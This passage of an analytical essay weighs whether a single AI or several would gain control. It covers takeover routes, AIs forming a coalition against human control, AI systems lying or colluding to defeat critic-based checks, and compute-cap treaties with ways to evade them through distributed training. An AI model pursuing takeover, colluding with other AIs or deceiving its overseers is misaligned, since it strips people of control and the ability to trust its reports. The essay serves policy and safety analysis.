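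State backing could widen a lead by providing money, electricity, permits and protection from spies. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo imagined that the leading companies would "go quiet" early in the takeoff, and that governments would nationalize some of them and fund them almost without limit. A government might also merge its companies' projects or make them share results. That would end the race within the country and give the combined project a larger lead over foreign ones. Given Christiano's concession about major powers, state backing is the easier route to a decisive advantage.

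### From the best AI to control of the world

An AI far ahead of its rivals would still begin inside data centers, with few ways to act on the physical world. Kokotajlo expects it to direct people first. Companies could hire millions of unskilled workers and have the AI coach them through construction jobs over their phones. Companies could also convert car factories to make robots, which would then build more factories and robots.

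How long this takes depends mostly on how fast the robots can multiply. Going from a million robots to a billion takes ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year and ten months at one a month. Kokotajlo points to grass, which doubles every few weeks, as proof that growth that fast is physically possible. The example is weak evidence of how soon engineers could match it with machines that need motors, mines and chips from factories that take years to build.

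An AI might gain military power without a robot economy. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, mentions drone swarms, new electromagnetic weapons and decisive cyberattacks as possible routes. Cyberattacks need the least new hardware, so they could be the first way a lead in software becomes a military lead.

However, rivals would try to stop the leader. Kokotajlo expects governments to treat another country's intelligence explosion as a threat to their existence, much as they would a hostile neighbor's nuclear program. They may fear that the leader's AI will find a way to disable their nuclear weapons, and so have a reason to act while those weapons still work. The largest data centers are few, easy to spot and impossible to move, so a nuclear power could threaten them at any time during the buildup. To dominate the world, the leader would need either to keep its progress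 secret or to have a lead long enough to complete the software takeoff and build a defense.

The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use that monopoly to take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had reasons not to try. Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" refers only to having the ability to take over, and a cautious or ethical leader might never use it.

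Kokotajlo thinks a company is more likely to take over a government through politics than by fighting it. Small groups have often gained control of large states from within. A company could use its AI for lobbying and political campaigns until it controlled the government, and he usually imagines that the AI has already taken over the company. A government's nuclear weapons would not protect it from this, though foreign governments would still have theirs.

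He also doubts that several leading systems would necessarily hold each other in check. He told Rodriguez that if up to five companies each ran a million copies of one to three top models, about ten minds would decide almost everything. In his review he described a scenario in which powerful AIs form a coalition against human control. Having several AIs of equal strength would make such a coalition stronger.

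## What could keep power spread among several systems?

People who would rather have several strong AIs than one usually hope for a balance of power. If one AI or its owner tried to take over, the others would notice and resist, much as states ally against a would-be conqueror. This works only if the others are ready in time and would rather stop the attacker than join it. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the other AIs join the attacker in a coalition against human control.

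### Time to defend

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the timing in a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. In their model, a power-seeking AI finishes its takeoff and starts preparing an attack that would permanently disable its only rival. The rival finishes its own takeoff later and starts preparing a defense. Only the attacker survives if

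attack time < lag + defense time

The lag is the time between the starts of the two takeoffs. Suppose it is seven weeks, which was OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in September 2026, and a defense takes three weeks. Both AIs then survive only if an attack takes more than ten weeks. The length of the takeoff doesn't affect this result because, in this model, it is the same for both. Bostrom instead compared the lead with the length of the takeoff. A faster takeoff could still favor the leader, because its AI would grow much stronger during the lag and might need less time to attack.

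Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider someone who expects a lag of months but attacks and defenses that take only days. With their sample probabilities, the chance of a single survivor is at least 92 percent. So even leads as short as today's would allow a balance only if attacks were slow. People could slow attacks, for instance, by securing power grids and chip factories before any AI is strong enough to threaten them.

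The model also assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can and that the two AIs can't bargain. A leader unsure of winning might prefer a deal, and an AI that still obeyed its developer would not attack on its own.

### Rivals or partners

A deal between AIs could prevent a war and still be bad for people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a world in which several powers later unite by treaty, since they would all gain from avoiding conflict. He also described how competition could hurt people without any collusion. If companies can copy digital workers cheaply, wages could fall below what a person needs to live on.

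*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) weighs two opposing views. The Foresight Institute, in its book *Gaming the Future*, hopes that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. Yudkowsky replies that superintelligences with different goals would cooperate well enough to act as one. They could predict one another by reasoning about each other's code, which people can't do, so people would have no place in the coalition. The AIs might then respect checks and balances among themselves while ruling people as an unchecked government. Similarly, rival European powers agreed in the 1880s on rules for dividing up Africa without consulting Africans. *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* also rejects the idea of playing misaligned AIs off against each other.

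In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that collusion among AI systems is fragile. He expects AI to consist of many separate services, each developed for a task such as translation or engineering design, rather than a few all-purpose agents. To get a reliable answer from systems that might lie, he would have several of them propose answers and several others criticize them, since one honest critic is enough to expose a deception. He would also run each system without memory of earlier questions and give it only the information it needs, so that it could not develop a way to collude with the others.

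Adding critics helps only if they differ. If each of twenty critics would go along with a deception 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all twenty would do so only 12 percent of the time. If they were copies of one model and always made the same choice as each other, the figure would still be 90 percent.

Drexler lists small numbers, similar histories and repeated dealings in the open among the conditions that make collusion easier. The leading companies' AIs are few and have similar histories, and they could deal with each other repeatedly and openly if they worked in the same markets for years. His argument is therefore much more convincing for checks that one developer sets up inside its own laboratory than for a balance among rival companies' AIs.

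Weaker systems already provide some evidence about collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which adaptive market programs settled on prices above the competitive level through repeated dealings, without any explicit agreement. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) warns that agents based on the same model are more likely to coordinate, because each tends to guess what the others will do. It cites an experiment in which collusion among language models fell when there were more agents and more kinds of them. It recommends mixing models from different providers and regularly adding newcomers that have not learned the others' habits. However, fixing prices is much easier than carrying out a joint takeover, so these results are only weak evidence of how superintelligences would behave.

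### If only some of them care

Sutskever told Patel he hoped the first several very powerful AIs would care about sentient life. Nobody has built such systems, so he was guessing when he said this might be easier to achieve than an AI that cares only about people. His reason was that the AI would itself be sentient and might understand others by the same means it uses to understand itself.

Patel objected that an AI that cared about all sentient beings might not put people first, because most sentient beings would eventually be AIs. If each copy of a model counted as a sentient being, the hypothetical solar-powered cluster alone could hold more of them than there are people. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one. For the long run, he reluctantly suggested that people could become part AI through brain implants and so understand what their AIs understood.

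Developers may succeed in giving human values to some of the first systems and fail with others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If there were only one AI, humanity would have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, but in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would be on humanity's side, and people might survive as members of a coalition. They tentatively prefer a large population, unless the AIs would fight long wars in which people became collateral damage.

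With only a few AIs, the answer depends on how many of them have to care. The table gives the odds for five systems, assuming each turns out well or badly independently of the others.

| Chance that each one cares | Just one system | At least one of five cares | At least three of five care | All five care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 41 percent | 0.9 percent | 0.001 percent |
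| 50 percent | 50 percent | 97 percent | 50 percent | 3 percent |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | over 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 59 percent |

Five AIs are much safer than one if a single caring AI can protect people from the rest, but more dangerous if a single uncaring AI can cause a catastrophe, for example with an engineered virus. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) leans toward the second possibility. It conjectures that peace requires every advanced AI to expect a loss from attempting a takeover, since one that expects a gain could start a conflict that draws in the others. Its proofs cover only one AI facing one human side.

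The five systems would not be independent, either, because their developers use similar data and methods. If one company's approach to safety fails, the others' may well fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, either all five systems care or none do, so having five does not raise the chance that at least one does.

Other systems would also soon follow Sutskever's "first several." Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can retrain a model to behave differently. If the lag stayed that short, the caring systems would have little time to prepare for others that didn't care.

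### One project or several

Governments could change the number of controllers directly. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Who would control the strongest AI | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| One joint Western project | the project's leaders and the US government | a small group seizes control of the project |
| Several competing projects | about five companies, as now | the companies neglect safety to win, or one pulls far ahead |
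| International limits on training | the United States and China, which would both have to approve larger runs | someone trains in secret or finds much better methods |

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one Western project with several. Merging the Western developers would end the race between them and pool their chips. At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. At the Llama models' rate of improvement, that increase in compute would add 3 to 8 index points, equivalent to two to seven months of progress. A project with a longer lead over China would have time to pause for safety work at the crucial time. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try harder to steal the model.

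Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. The merged project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would not need to sell its best AI to anyone, so the rest of the world would fall further behind. Its founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but a powerful project could drop these more easily than it could ignore a competitor.

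Forethought describes the note as rough and its conclusion as very uncertain. The conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control, a risk Forethought puts below 10 percent. Someone who thinks this is much more likely has more reason to accept concentrated power, provided that a merger would slow the race, which Forethought doubts.

Even if there are several projects, one may pull far ahead of the others. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell access to models close to its best cheaply, and to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and a tenfold gap is about ten months of progress. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer than that today, so the rule on weights would change nothing between them. In a takeoff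 where effective compute doubled every month, it would keep rivals within three and a half months of the leader. Rivals would still need enough chips to run the models they bought, and every sale would give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

A joint project could also include many countries. *AGI and World Government*, by Forethought, considers whether the first project to succeed after a large intelligence explosion could become the world's government in practice. The voting rules inside the project would then matter more than the number of projects. In a podcast, Forethought discusses a possible model in Intelsat, a consortium of countries that ran communications satellites as commercial infrastructure. Member countries of a project like that would share one AI, but a country with few votes might have little control over it.

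### A limit on training

One way to cap the most powerful AI, as Sutskever wished, is to limit the compute used to train it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, offers a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It sets most of the limits below, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) includes one for post-training. The times assume that chips run at 30 percent of their 8-bit peak speed.

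| Activity | Limit | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training without approval | 10²² FLOP | 12 days on 16 H100e |
| Any post-training | 10²³ FLOP | four months on 16 H100e |
| Any training | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1/500 of Grok 4's training compute |
| Chips outside monitored sites | 16 H100e | about $500,000 in 2025 |

An unmonitored cluster of the largest legal size would need more than three years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while Colossus 2 could do it in 19 minutes. Inspectors would therefore have to find and watch the world's existing chips as well as new ones. The post-training limit is also strict, since the reinforcement learning that turned a DeepSeek model into R1-Zero probably used slightly more than 10²³ FLOP.

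A developer could get around a limit on cluster size alone by linking several smaller clusters or using one of them for longer, so the draft limits the total compute of each training run and restricts research on distributed training.

#### How better methods weaken the limit

As methods improve, a fixed limit allows stronger AI every year. If methods improve by a factor of g a year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP will match what 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP buys today after

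ln(500) / ln(g) years

Scher and colleagues use a rate of threefold a year. The table also shows Patel and Han's 1.57-fold and Epoch AI's guess of tenfold.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of Grok 4's compute | Time until one chip does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 14 years | 6 years |
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 1.2 years |

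If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, the treaty's technical body would have to cut the training limit to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years to hold capability constant. It would also have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

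They therefore want to ban research that would bring superintelligence closer, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. The limit might slow research even without a ban. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable improvements show up mainly in large runs, researchers confined to small runs would find fewer of them.

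On the other hand, AI can now do some AI research itself. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to come before AI could substantially automate this research, because governments would otherwise have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. METR found that AI already speeds up Anthropic's research, which suggests that governments may soon need to control both.

#### Who would control the limit

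The draft would let the many users of existing models keep them but would concentrate control over new ones. The United States and China would form its executive council, which would decide unanimously. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Other countries would join later. MIRI argues that the agreement could work without all of them if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

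Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralized chips and the monitoring of researchers. They answer that without a treaty, one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only if, without one, superintelligence would arrive soon and obey its owners.

A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and cooperate in measures to stop it from pursuing superintelligence. A government that broke the agreement could act much faster. Under the assumptions in the table of limits, Colossus 2 would need about a week to do as much computing as Grok 4's entire training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger and rely on monitoring, sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks on the facilities. Destroying the chips would give more warning, but people would also lose the use of today's AI.

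A limit on training also would not equalize the number of copies each owner can run. The owner of the largest cluster could still run millions of copies of an existing model.

### Open weights and volunteers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of organizations could control the model instead of just one. Nobody can undo the release, so no single company or government can then cut off access to the model. But the copies still need chips. Ten thousand organizations with 16 H100e each would have 160,000 H100e, about a ninth of what Colossus 2 has, so its owner could run about nine times as many copies of the model as all of them together.

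Organizations that use the same open model may share its flaws, so having many controllers does not guarantee variety among the systems. These organizations also depend on a few companies to keep publishing new models. If those companies stopped, users would keep the old models but fall further behind the frontier each month.

Volunteers could avoid that dependence by training large models on thousands of computers connected over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concludes that this is technically feasible even at frontier scale. Home connections typically upload about 60 megabits per second, and at that speed ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. But low-communication methods such as DiLoCo send far less data. The company Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter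 model, with 6 × 10²² FLOP. The machines worked independently for 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates.

Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression would allow a run with about 64 times as much compute over the same connections, and sending updates in the background would allow another fourfold increase. Together they would bring a run like INTELLECT-1 to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 percent of the compute used for Grok 4. Quality would suffer somewhat. Going from one group of machines to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and if that trend continued to 10,000 groups, a run would need six times as much compute for the same result.

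Finding enough chips is the harder problem. The largest volunteer runs have used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Their compute has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will. It uses two precedents to estimate how far volunteer networks could grow.

| Precedent | Size | What it could do in AI training |
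|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days |
| Bitcoin, whose miners earn money for computing | $30 billion of equipment | about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, if the same money bought AI chips |

These precedents suggest that the largest volunteer runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold. At 20-fold a year, they would reach that limit in one to three years, sooner than the three to six years Epoch AI gives. Even a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be only 6 percent of what Meta's Hyperion site could do in nine months from 2028. Epoch AI therefore thinks volunteers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Bitcoin grew because it paid its miners, and a training network would need to reward people in a similar way for the use of their chips.

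Volunteers can more easily help with reinforcement learning, which needs less communication between machines. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 groups of machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. So volunteers could adapt an open model to their own purposes, even if a large company had to train it first.

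A volunteer network far too small to compete with Colossus 2 could still break MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Templar, the largest such network that Epoch AI found, ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in late 2025. At that speed it would pass the limit in 13 days. If each participant kept to 16 H100e or fewer, none of them would need a monitored site.
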